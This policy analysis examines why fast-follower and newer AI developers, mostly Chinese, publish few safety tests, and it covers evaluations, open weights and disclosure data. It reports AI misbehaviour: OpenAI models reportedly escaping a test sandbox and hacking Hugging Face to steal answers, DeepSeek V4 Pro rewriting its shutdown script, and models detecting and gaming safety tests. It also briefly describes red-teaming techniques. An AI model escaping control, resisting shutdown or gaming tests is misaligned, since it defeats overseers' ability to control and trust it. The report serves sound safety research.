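# Safety capacity gaps at fast-follower and newer frontier AI developers

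## Which developers and which safety measures are in question

Safety capacity is the knowledge, staff, money, computing power and routines that an AI developer needs to find and reduce its models' risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build most of the strongest models, have spent years acquiring it and publish long accounts of their tests. Other companies now release models of nearly the same ability but publish far less about safety. Some are fast followers, which reach a given capability some months after the first developer, often at lower cost and with published methods. Others are newer frontier developers, which were recently founded or scaled rapidly and whose models are at or within about a year of the best available. Several companies fit both descriptions. Either kind of company may lack the capacity for safety testing, or it may have or be able to get that capacity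 but choose not to test.

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou start-up, released its V3.2 model in December 2025. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the model's technical paper, reports scores on nineteen benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding, web search and tool use. On reasoning, V3.2 scored about level with OpenAI's GPT-5 and somewhat behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The paper reports no safety tests. Its closest reference to safety is a mention of "human alignment" data in the final training. The researchers omitted this data from Speciale, an experimental variant they trained only on reasoning data.

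DeepSeek's researchers clearly know how to build tests. In their paper, they describe a system that assembled tens of thousands of working software environments, each with an automatic check on whether a fault had been fixed. But testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires different knowledge, and the paper doesn't indicate whether anyone at DeepSeek had it.

Within the week, *The problem with DeepSeek*, an article by Shakeel Hashim in the newsletter Transformer, drew attention to the omission. Hashim wrote that DeepSeek appeared to have done no safety testing before release, but acknowledged that the company might have run tests without publishing the results. Outsiders could not tell whether it had. Hashim also thought V3.2 was probably too weak to be dangerous, so the complaint was more about the practice than about this model.

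### The developers and their standing in late 2026

| Developer | Founded | Kind of company | Main models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2023 | Chinese start-up, offshoot of a hedge fund | DeepSeek V and R series |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | Chinese start-up | Kimi |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 2019 | Chinese start-up with university roots | GLM |
| MiniMax | 2021 | Chinese start-up | MiniMax M series |
| StepFun | 2023 | Chinese start-up | Step |
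| Alibaba | 1999 | Chinese technology group | Qwen |
| ByteDance | 2012 | Chinese technology group, owner of Douyin | Doubao |
| Tencent | 1998 | Chinese technology group, owner of WeChat | Hunyuan (Hy) |
| xAI | 2023 | US company, now part of SpaceX | Grok |
| Mistral | 2023 | French start-up | Mistral |
| Meta | 2004 | US technology group | Llama, Muse |

The developers on this list differ more in size than in nationality. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) describes DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai as having tight limits on computing power and each focusing on a single flagship model. Alibaba has its own cloud business and can maintain a whole family of models. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meta each employ tens of thousands of people, so a claim that they lack the resources for safety work would be much harder to believe than the same claim from Moonshot. Meta is included mainly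 for comparison, as a rich company that improved its safety practices late.

How far these companies trail depends a good deal on how the gap is measured. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a public closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 days when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025. These figures compare only public models, and the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

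Other measures put the followers further back. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, revised its index of general ability to base 60% of the score on private test sets or held-out answers. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had been three points behind the leader on the old version, scored 46 on the new one, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 each scored 32. Part of the change may come from models having had too much prior exposure to public tests, but the firm also swapped in new tasks, and Kimi did worst on the scientific ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In June the former White House adviser David Sacks put the overall US lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's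 AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

xAI stands closer to the top. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gave the company's August model 61 points on the older index, two fewer than the leader. Meta's Muse Wonder held fourth place in a November ranking by user votes, which IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reprinted for Chinese readers. No Chinese model made the top twenty there, and Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked below its own predecessor, a reminder that votes record what people like and not what a model can do. On the agent ranking of the same site, Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max entered at eighteenth and Tencent's Hy4 also won a place. For Mistral and MiniMax the comparisons are a year older. Meinhardt and colleagues list Mistral Large 3 among the top few open models of December 2025, and MiniMax's M2 scored below V3.2 on every benchmark for which DeepSeek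 gave both results.

General ability is also a poor guide to dangerous ability. British and American government testers gave a set of cyberattack tasks to Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of K3.1 Pro. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models, even though K3 was just below Grok 4.6 on the general index that summer. A low score like this could reassure a developer, but only after someone has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

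### What a well-equipped developer does before a release

The work begins with a threat model, a written account of who might do serious harm with the AI model, how they would do it, and which step they cannot manage today. One threat model might describe a criminal with little training who wants to break into a hospital's network but cannot find a usable flaw. Writing a threat model takes experts in the relevant field, such as security engineers or virologists, and hardly any equipment.

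The next measure is the dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can carry out, or give serious help with, severe harms such as cyberattacks or weapons development. To test the hospital case, engineers build copies of vulnerable networks on isolated machines, give the model an attacker's tools and count the break-ins. For biology, specialists write questions about laboratory work whose answers are not on the web, or they watch novices attempt tasks with and without the model's help. These evaluations require the scarcest specialists and a good deal of computing power. The isolation also has to hold, and a company running its first evaluation has reason to be careful, because even OpenAI has reportedly lost control of a test. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI models under test reportedly found an unknown software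 flaw, escaped their sealed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the test answers.

A test result means little without elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. Without it, a low score may only reflect weak prompting or tools. DeepSeek's capability results illustrate how much elicitation can matter. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, V3.2 scored 51.4 in a plain set-up and 67.6 when it was allowed to clear old search results from its working memory and continue. For an informatics olympiad, DeepSeek's researchers generated 500 solutions to each problem, filtered out the invalid ones and submitted the 50 with the longest written reasoning. Safety testers need to make a similar effort, and they usually need a version of the model that does not refuse, because a refusal hides what the model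 could have done. They also need a budget, since Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 35 points on its lowest effort setting and 58 on its highest, which cost ten times as much per task.

Red teamers try to make a model behave harmfully so that they can find its weaknesses before release. They disguise requests, split them into innocent-looking pieces, switch languages, or plant instructions in a web page that the model will read. A company can hire red teamers by the week, but it has to set aside time for them before release, because they need to test the nearly finished model while engineers can still change it.

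The findings should then shape the safeguards, which limit misuse of a model. Engineers train some safeguards, such as refusals, into the model itself. Others, such as filters and account monitoring, run on the developer's servers and need staff for as long as the model is on offer. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. If followers lag by three to eight months, they would reach comparable ability within the year, unless they are further behind in biology than in general.

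Somebody must then decide whether to release the model. This step costs almost nothing, but it requires a person who reads the results and whose refusal would stand even if it delayed the launch. Many companies settle part of the decision beforehand in a safety framework, a published policy stating which capabilities would trigger which protections and who decides. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy on 3 December 2026, a year after V3.2. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the policy requires separate approvals for offering a model online and for letting people download it.

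The last step is the system card, a document published with a model that reports how it was tested and what was found. Some developers call it a model card. Once the tests exist, a few people can write it in days. Good developers make most of these steps routine, so that they happen at every release without a fresh decision. For example, a developer might require a certain test before publishing weights. If a step isn't routine, staff have to argue for the time to do it at each launch, usually against colleagues who expect a competitor to launch soon.

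### Why open weights raise the stakes

Mistral and most of the Chinese developers in the table release some or all of their main models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters. After release, the developer cannot withdraw the model or enforce safeguards on it. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) distinguishes open weights from open source, which also includes the training data and code that others would need to study or rebuild the model.

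People who download a model's weights can run it without the developer's filters or account monitoring, and a user with modest skill can also train out its refusals. In 2026 DeepSeek paid Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, to test its V4 Pro model. *ChinaTechNews* reported in *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of trials without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with filters on. Testers also found ways around the hosted service's safeguards, Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*.

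A company that discovers a hazard in a hosted model can add a filter or switch the model off, but if it has released the weights, it can only publish a warning. Hashim cites Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually removed it, but copies still circulate. Other developers also build on open models, so a fault in the original can carry over to their versions. Meinhardt and colleagues report that in September 2025 adaptations of Chinese models made up 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face.

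Some factors reduce the risks of releasing open weights. DeepSeek argues, correctly, that openness lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, but this inspection comes too late to stop a release. Size limits misuse somewhat, because few people own hardware that could run a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A staged release helps more. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot put the model online on 23 October and promised the weights by 4 November. That gave outsiders up to twelve days to test the model before its weights were due to be released irreversibly, which is useful only if Moonshot would have held them back over a bad result.

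### Content-safety testing is a different activity

Chinese developers test their models before offering them to the public because Chinese rules require it. Most of this is content-safety testing, which checks for prohibited or offensive output, including political content the rules forbid. Testers ask the model a long list of questions and count the unacceptable answers. Reviewers need to know the rules and the language, but they don't need laboratory knowledge or simulated networks.

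Content-safety testing and dangerous-capability evaluation can produce opposite results for the same model. A content-safety tester scores a refusal as a success. Someone measuring dangerous capability has to get past refusals to find out what the model could do for a person who had removed them. A model may decline every question on a sensitive list and still write working attack code when an engineer asks for help with a "security audit". Experience with content rules gives a company reviewers, test software and a habit of checking before launch, but not anyone who can judge whether a protocol for growing a virus would work.

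### Untested, unpublished or badly tested

A company that has published no safety tests may still have run some privately, though critics often say that such a company "does no safety testing." A developer that ran no tests does not know what it has released, whereas one that ran them privately may know very well and may have acted on the results, but its customers and governments have to take that on trust. Bad testing is harder to spot because it can come with a long and reassuring system card. The testers may have given up after a few plain prompts, or treated a model's refusal to do a task as proof that it couldn't. Even good testing can miss dangerous abilities before release, because models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn.

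Outsiders can expose weak testing by testing a model after its release and finding abilities that the developer's own figures missed. They cannot find out whether the developer has unpublished results unless an insider speaks or a regulator asks. A commissioned evaluation with a guarantee of publication solves part of this problem. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that the evaluators designed, ran and interpreted the tests themselves, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the fee did not depend on the outcome. Those terms protect the report from its sponsor's influence, but its quality still depends on how hard the evaluators pushed the model. DeepSeek's technical paper for V3.2 offers nothing comparable, so readers cannot tell whether the company ran no tests or ran them without disclosing it.

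## How a lack of capacity can be told apart from a decision not to test

A company that skips dangerous-capability evaluations may be unable to run them. Or it may think they aren't worth running, doubt the risks, rely on what the leading companies found in similar models, or spend its effort on the different tests its government requires. Several of these explanations can apply to one company, but they call for different remedies. Training and shared tools, for example, mainly help companies that are unable to test. Published documents alone are rarely enough to tell which explanations apply, because a company may have run tests it didn't report.

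### Why a developer might not test

One reason to think that developers lack the capacity to test is that safety testing is a young field outside a few companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 commentary, describes Chinese work on evaluations and safeguards as far less developed than American and British work. Until that year, Chinese researchers had paid limited attention to whether models could help spread biological or nuclear weapons. China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, a network of existing institutions launched that February, had no dedicated staff or budget. A start-up in Hangzhou or Beijing therefore had few experienced testers to hire. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast interview, founder Brian Tse said that Concordia AI helps leading labs write and implement safety frameworks, which suggests that some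 of them wanted help.

But China did have people who could run safety tests. By the summer of 2025, Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed institute, had assessed more than twenty models across seven kinds of risk, and Shanghai AI Lab had borrowed its test software from the British government's institute. A commercial developer could have asked Concordia or Shanghai AI Lab for help. A shortage of testers in China also cannot explain any missing tests at xAI, which recruits in California alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

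Others attribute the gaps to a choice. In CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, a 2025 think-tank commentary, Matt Pearl and two colleagues argued that DeepSeek gave up protections to satisfy the Chinese Communist Party's desire for speed and influence. They inferred this motive from the model's weak safeguards, but a company without safety staff would also have produced a model with weak safeguards. A simpler argument is that a developer can choose not to test without any political motive, because it has to pay for the tests and wait for the results, while most of the people a dangerous model would hurt are outside the company.

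Testing for dangerous capabilities costs a leading company little compared with training. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, put it at about $25 million, a thousandth of his low estimate of $25 billion for training GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that 1% was more realistic, mostly because of complexity, staff and delay. For a company that spends $100 million on a training run, the same $25 million programme would add a quarter to the cost. A follower can run a smaller programme, but a two-week test delays a model by two weeks however little it cost to train.

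Companies' records on voluntary safety commitments also suggest that the lack of testing is at least partly a choice. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the international safety commitments of the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them. DeepSeek signed a similar Chinese pledge in December 2024 but did not join other companies in renewing it the following summer. A company can sign a pledge without having the capacity to test, but one that knows it can't run the tests has an honest reason not to promise them.

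A developer that doesn't believe a danger exists has no reason to test for it, even if it has the money and skill to do so. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes commenters on Chinese technology forums who dismiss the warnings of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as alarmism. China's foreign ministry called American proposals for a slowdown "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026), though a government can reject a slowdown and still want tests. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies expect AI to match human ability but not far exceed it. That belief would make a loss of human control seem unlikely.

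Such disbelief is usually partial. Someone who doubts that an AI could escape its makers may still accept that it could write attack code. Not everyone shares the disbelief, either. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, but he makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive. jacquesthibs notes that the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned in November 2026 that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival.

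Legal duties can also draw effort away from other safety work. According to The Cognitive Revolution, China's compulsory pre-launch tests already went further than any American rule in 2025. Companies meet the content rules with special training and keyword filters. ChinaTalk's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* describes how Qihoo 360, a Chinese security company, showed off its filter when it launched its model. A manager whose model has passed the official tests may sincerely believe that the safety work is finished. This explanation applies only to developers under Chinese rules, and it is incomplete even for them, because China's national standards also mention catastrophic risks such as loss of control.

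### Relying on the leading companies' tests

A follower could argue that the leading companies have already done its testing. Suppose Anthropic tests a model in January, finds that it gives little help with weapons, and sells it to millions of people without a disaster. A rival that releases a model with the same scores in June might reasonably expect the same result. Repeating the tests would then use scarce specialists' time on a question Anthropic has already answered. No developer appears to have publicly defended its omissions this way, but it is probably the best argument for a small company that is some months behind. A more cynical version is that one more dangerous model makes little difference if such models are going to exist anyway. Hashim worried in Transformer that DeepSeek's apparent negligence would encourage American companies to reason like that.

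Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks contradict the argument's assumption that models with equal scores are equally dangerous. Another follower's model might be more dangerous than others with the same scores. Safety training also varies. CSIS cites an early-2025 test by Cisco in which DeepSeek's model blocked none of the harmful prompts, while OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% and Google's Gemini 64%. Those models are long out of date, and refusal rates don't measure ability, but nobody could have predicted DeepSeek's result from OpenAI's.

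Some traits change from one release to the next. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a lab called Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could recognise when they were being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to near American levels within months. A developer relying on older findings, even about its own models, would have missed the change. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the same month, and Axios reported that it matched models like Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at carrying out tasks with tools. A developer that follows this closely has less experience to borrow from others and can't point to years of harmless use.

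The argument that a follower can rely on a leading company's tests is weakest when the follower releases its model's weights. Leading companies often conclude only that a model is safe to offer with safeguards, and a follower can't enforce safeguards on weights it has released. The leader's findings may then count against the follower's release. If a leading company added safeguards because its tests could not rule out serious help with biological weapons, a follower with an equally able model has reason to fear that releasing the weights would make such help permanently available. A follower can still use the leaders' results to decide what to test, and a short comparison on the same tasks would cost much less than a full testing programme.

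### The same dispute over treaties

Scholars of international relations have long debated a similar question about whether states that fail to keep a treaty are unable or unwilling to do so. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that governments rarely break their obligations on purpose. More often, the wording is ambiguous, the state lacks the means to do what it promised, or the necessary changes take time. One of their examples is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the members had fully reported their use of the harmful chemicals. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that did not know how to collect the data. Threatening these countries would have achieved little because they needed technical help.

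Chayes and Chayes also distinguish between duties to act and duties to refrain. A state needs engineers and money to destroy its nuclear weapons, but even a poor state can refrain from testing a bomb in the atmosphere. The same distinction applies to AI developers. A start-up may be unable to test a model for biological dangers, but it can keep the weights on its own servers until someone has tested it. It may lose users by doing so, but it needs no expertise. A lack of capacity is therefore a better excuse for not testing the model than for releasing it untested.

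Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, reply that high rates of compliance prove little, because governments mostly sign treaties that require small changes. They imagine a school board member who hears few mistakes at concerts after a cut in rehearsals and decides that rehearsals are useless, without noticing that the orchestras now play easier pieces.

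One argument that harder promises need enforcement uses a model of two countries that agree to reduce their tariffs. In the model, as the agreed reduction grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% reduction, but even the threat of endless retaliation can't sustain a reduction of more than about 37%.

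The real cases can hardly be explained by incapacity. Developed countries broke fishing limits although they could have monitored their fleets. Oil tankers dumped far more oil at sea than the rules allowed until a new agreement began requiring separate ballast tanks in 1978. The tanks were expensive, but nearly all owners installed them. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

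Inability is a more believable explanation for a failure when the failure brought little benefit. It is a believable reason for a government's failure to report its chemical data, which gained the government little, but a much weaker excuse for overfishing, which was profitable. By this reasoning, an AI developer's failure to run a safety test deserves more suspicion if it saves three weeks before a launch than if it saves nothing. A signed pledge or published policy is weak evidence of good intentions until the company has had to delay a release to honour it.

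### When capacity is itself a choice

The fishing countries lacked monitoring because they had decided not to pay for it. Similarly, an AI company that could hire testers this year but doesn't will lack capacity next year because of that decision. If its managers then say that nobody on the staff can assess biological risks, that will be true, but they will still be responsible for the gap. DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026). A company with that much money can't attribute a lack of testers to a lack of funds for long.

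Even a well-funded developer needs time to build expertise. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) defines a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. This ability depends largely on what the firm's people already know, just as students who know one programming language learn a second more easily. A firm can hire an expert, but newcomers need time to learn how the firm works, and their colleagues need enough background to understand them. A lone virologist at an AI company might write an excellent test but struggle to explain to the engineers why the model's answers are alarming.

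Fast followers can clearly absorb and apply outside knowledge about building models, since they use other companies' published methods within months. Cybersecurity testing is fairly close to that work, but biological testing isn't, so a follower might be able to test for cybersecurity risks and still lack the capacity to test for biological ones.

Cohen and Levinthal also describe how a firm that neglects a fast-moving field can find itself locked out. It has to spend more to catch up later, and it may not notice the signs that catching up is worthwhile, because it needs some expertise to judge the value of acquiring more. A developer with no biosecurity staff may dismiss biological risks because nobody there could recognise one. In that case, its apparent disbelief is partly ignorance, which training could cure. Cohen and Levinthal were writing about commercial innovation, where a firm that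 misses an advance can see its rivals succeed with it, whereas a developer may never find out that its model has helped a criminal.

The distinction between inability and unwillingness matters most over short periods. It matters where specialists are too scarce to hire even at a good salary, and where a lab has grown from a small research group into a frontier developer within months. A missing biology test is weak evidence of such a lab's intentions in its first year, but much stronger evidence two years and several funding rounds later. The distinction also matters to anyone deciding whether to offer help now. A developer that neglected hiring last year still can't run the test today, and if its managers have changed their minds, help will work regardless of who was to blame.

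### A simple model

Let B be the benefit that a developer sees in testing a model, and c the cost to the developer, including any delay. The developer tests if B is greater than c. Capacity lowers c, because experienced staff with working tools can test faster. The benefit has several parts:

B = p × L + R

Here p is the developer's estimate of the chance that testing will reveal a problem it would fix. L is the loss it would avoid by fixing the problem, and R is what it gains from the testing itself, such as customers' trust or avoiding a fine. p is lower if the developer doesn't believe in the risks or relies on the leading companies' results. L includes harm to strangers only if the developer cares about them or would have to compensate them. If the law requires only content-safety tests, R may be close to zero for dangerous-capability evaluations.

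Ash, Birch and Cedar are three imaginary labs, and all the figures that follow are invented. Testing costs each lab $10 million, of which $6 million goes on building the tests and $4 million on staff time and delay. Then somebody releases a shared tool that supplies the tests for free, and each lab's cost falls to $4 million.

| Lab (invented) | p | L | R | B | Tests when c is $10m? | Tests when c is $4m? |
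|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 1% | $100m | $1m | $2m | No | No |
| Birch | 5% | $100m | $1m | $6m | No | Yes |
| Cedar | 10% | $100m | $5m | $15m | Yes | Yes |

The tool changes only Birch's decision, because only Birch's B lies between the old cost and the new one. Cedar saves $6 million but would have tested anyway. Before the tool appeared, an outsider comparing Ash with Birch would have seen that neither lab ran tests, but not that Birch was much easier to persuade.

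Now suppose a new law makes testing worth another $3 million to each lab, because it would avoid a fine. Without the tool, the law doesn't change which labs test, because Birch's B rises only to $9 million, which is still below the cost. With the tool, Ash's B of $5 million is enough, so all three labs test. Training could instead raise B by raising p. If an expert convinced Ash that the chance of finding a problem was 5%, its B would rise to $6 million, and with the tool it would test even without the law.

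Companies choose how much effort to put into testing as well as whether to test, and a lab that tests only to avoid a fine will probably buy the cheapest test that satisfies the inspector. Publishing the results is a separate decision. Writing up finished tests takes little work, so a company that tested and published nothing probably saw no advantage in publishing, or expected the results to embarrass it.

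### What each explanation predicts

Developers would behave differently under each explanation. Some safety measures are cheap enough for any company, including writing a threat model, naming a person who can stop a release, publishing tests it has already run, or letting outsiders try the model before the weights are released.

| Explanation | Company size | New money | Cheap measures | Free tools | Legal duties |
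|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing capacity | Larger companies test more | Testing grows once new staff have settled in | Even small companies take them | Companies adopt them quickly | Companies try to comply, but late or badly |
| Not worth the cost | Matters only if larger companies have more to lose | Goes to models and chips | Companies take those that don't delay or embarrass them | Companies use them if the remaining cost is low | Companies comply quickly once penalties exceed the cost |
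| Disbelief in the risks | No effect | No effect | Companies skip them | Companies ignore them | Companies do the minimum |
| Reliance on leaders' tests | No effect, but testing grows as a company nears the lead | No effect | Companies cite the leaders' findings | Companies run brief comparisons | Companies ask to submit the leaders' results |
| Rules require something else | Companies under the same rules behave alike | Pays for more content reviewers | Companies take only those the rules name | Companies use them if they fit the official tests | Practice changes sharply once rules name dangerous capabilities |

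Cheap safety measures give the clearest evidence. Almost any developer can afford them, so a lack of capacity can't fully explain skipping them. Company size is weaker evidence, because a large company has more staff than a small one but also more customers to lose and more regulators watching it. Any of these could explain why it tests more thoroughly. Better testing after a new investment is also ambiguous, since investors may have required safety work as a condition of funding.

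If companies ignore a free tool, capacity is probably not the main obstacle, unless the tool requires background knowledge that they don't have. When the law requires testing, how quickly and how well a company responds is better evidence than whether it complies. A company that produces competent tests within weeks of a new law either had the capacity already or could buy it. A company that produces clumsy reports for a year might be struggling to learn, or it might be doing as little as it can get away with. If it keeps making the same mistakes after experts have shown it how to correct them, the second explanation becomes more likely.

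## What developers publish with their models

*Beijing Will Not Pace the Frontier* (October 2026), by the Californian technology research firm SemiAnalysis, examines what nine Chinese companies published about 857 models they released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. Four of the companies are large (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the search company Baidu) and five are start-ups (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun). According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the researchers could match a published safety result to a specific model for only 31 releases. Nine of those releases, or 1.1% of the total, had a result available by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. The other 13 presumably came with some statement about safety but no usable result.

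For these figures, SemiAnalysis counted a result only if it was a concrete published finding about a particular version of a model, as *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026) explains. The finding could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. A single table of refusal rates was enough, but a statement that the model had undergone red teaming would not have counted. Only four of the nine launch documents covered the model's behaviour, and only three documents included tests for cyberattack or biological capabilities. The launch note for Zhipu's GLM-5.3 came closest to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

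Sixteen of the results appeared after launch, with a median delay of 42 days and a maximum of 349. These companies could evidently produce results, but they either tested late or finished the tests in time and wrote them up afterwards. If they tested late, they could have had half of these results at launch by delaying each release six weeks or less. That is a long wait for a company that may be only about three months behind the leaders, but managers would have had the results while they could still stop the release.

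Starting the count in 2021 lowers the overall percentage somewhat, because few developers anywhere published safety results with a model that year. But old releases can't explain most of the gap. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, became common only from late 2024, and 93% of those in the count had no published safety results. A more serious weakness is that SemiAnalysis did not count American or European releases the same way. Google and Meta also put out many minor versions, and nobody knows what percentage they would get under the same count.

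### Large companies published less than start-ups

In SemiAnalysis's count, the large companies published fewer safety results than the start-ups, which suggests that a lack of money and staff doesn't explain why developers left results out.

| Developers | Releases | With a safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five start-ups | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Four large companies | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |
| Alibaba alone | 238 | 7 | 2.9% |
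| ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu | 302 | 4 | 1.3% |

Releases by the same company aren't separate decisions, so the table in effect compares the habits of nine companies, and one diligent start-up could account for much of the start-ups' lead. If each release were a separate decision, chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

The way SemiAnalysis counted variants probably also explains part of the difference between the large companies and the start-ups, but not all of it. A large company often releases a model in several sizes, and each may be counted as a separate release even though the company's safety results may cover only the biggest. For this to explain the whole gap, the large companies would need about three times as many entries per tested model as the start-ups, and ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu would need nearly five times as many. This counting is most likely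 to lower Alibaba's results, because its Qwen family is so large, yet Alibaba did better than the other three.

Another possible explanation is that start-ups have more to gain from publishing. A programmer in Berlin who is deciding whether to build on a model from an unfamiliar Chinese company may want some evidence that it is safe, whereas ByteDance can offer Doubao to people in China who already use its other apps. Alibaba's figures fit this explanation, because it has also used open models to attract foreign developers. If this is right, whether a company publishes depends less on how much money it has than on whether the people it wants to reach are likely to read the results.

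Large companies may also test more than start-ups but keep the results private. Let t be the share of releases that a group of companies tested, and d the share of those tests that it published. The count reveals only the product of the two:

published share = t × d

Suppose the large companies tested half of their releases and published 4% of the results, while the start-ups tested a tenth of theirs and published 63%. The large companies would have published results for 2% of their releases and the start-ups for 6.3%, so the large companies would look worse despite testing five times as often. The count therefore sets a minimum for how much each group tested, but it can't establish which group tested more.

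Even so, a shortage of resources doesn't easily explain the large companies' record. They could have afforded to test, and any that tested privately had already done the hard part. Something else must have kept them from publishing, such as secrecy, indifference or the absence of any rule requiring it. The same reason may apply to the start-ups, but they may also lack testers, and their 6.3% is low enough that both explanations could be true.

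The team that builds a large company's models doesn't always benefit from the company's wealth. At Tencent, it might have to compete with games and advertising for every new hire. Limited resources are a weaker excuse at Alibaba, where both the Qwen team and the central security team work on safety, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

### Uneven records within companies

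DeepSeek published a safety result when it launched V3 in December 2024. It published none at the launches of R1, V3.1 and V4, although a safety report on R1 followed months later. Over this period the company grew richer and better known, and its models became more capable. A lack of capacity normally eases as a company grows, so it can't easily explain why DeepSeek stopped publishing results at launch.

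One innocent explanation is that a single researcher may have added a safety table to the V3 paper, then moved to other work or had no time before the next launch. In that case, DeepSeek could run a simple safety test but had not made anyone responsible for repeating it. Making such tests routine requires a manager's decision more than expertise.

Zhipu has published some safety results every year since 2022, when it was a much smaller company. Its university roots may have helped, since academic papers on language models often include tests for bias or toxic language. Zhipu's record makes it hard to argue that a Chinese start-up can't afford to publish any safety results. But it doesn't show that Zhipu could have afforded a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations, because in most of those years it may have published only the results of cheaper tests, such as those for bias or toxic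 language.

DeepSeek also discloses little about matters unrelated to safety. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, published in December 2025 by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, gives the company one point or none for each item on a long list of possible disclosures. The first fifteen items concern training data, and DeepSeek got no points on eleven of them. It had not named the program it uses to collect web pages or explained how website owners could opt out. Someone had asked for the program's name on DeepSeek's public code page and received no reply.

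Answering that question would have taken a minute, so a lack of staff or expertise can't explain DeepSeek's silence. The company may have feared copyright claims or wanted to keep its data sources from competitors. Neither motive would apply to most safety results, but a company used to withholding information may withhold those too without considering each case.

Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek credit for saying that it filters hate speech, pornography and violence out of its training data, and for explaining why. It gave no point for how the filtering works, because DeepSeek had not said. Much of what companies publish about safety likewise describes a precaution without giving any figure that would help readers judge whether it worked. SemiAnalysis would not have classed such a statement as a result.

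### Missing documents in the United States and Europe

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, compares Chinese companies with American and European ones. For the summer 2026 edition of its index, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas. The table shows the overall score and the scores for three of these areas, on a scale where 4.0 is an A and 1.0 is a D.

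| Company | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | B- | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | B- | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | F | D- | D | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | D | D | 0.65 |
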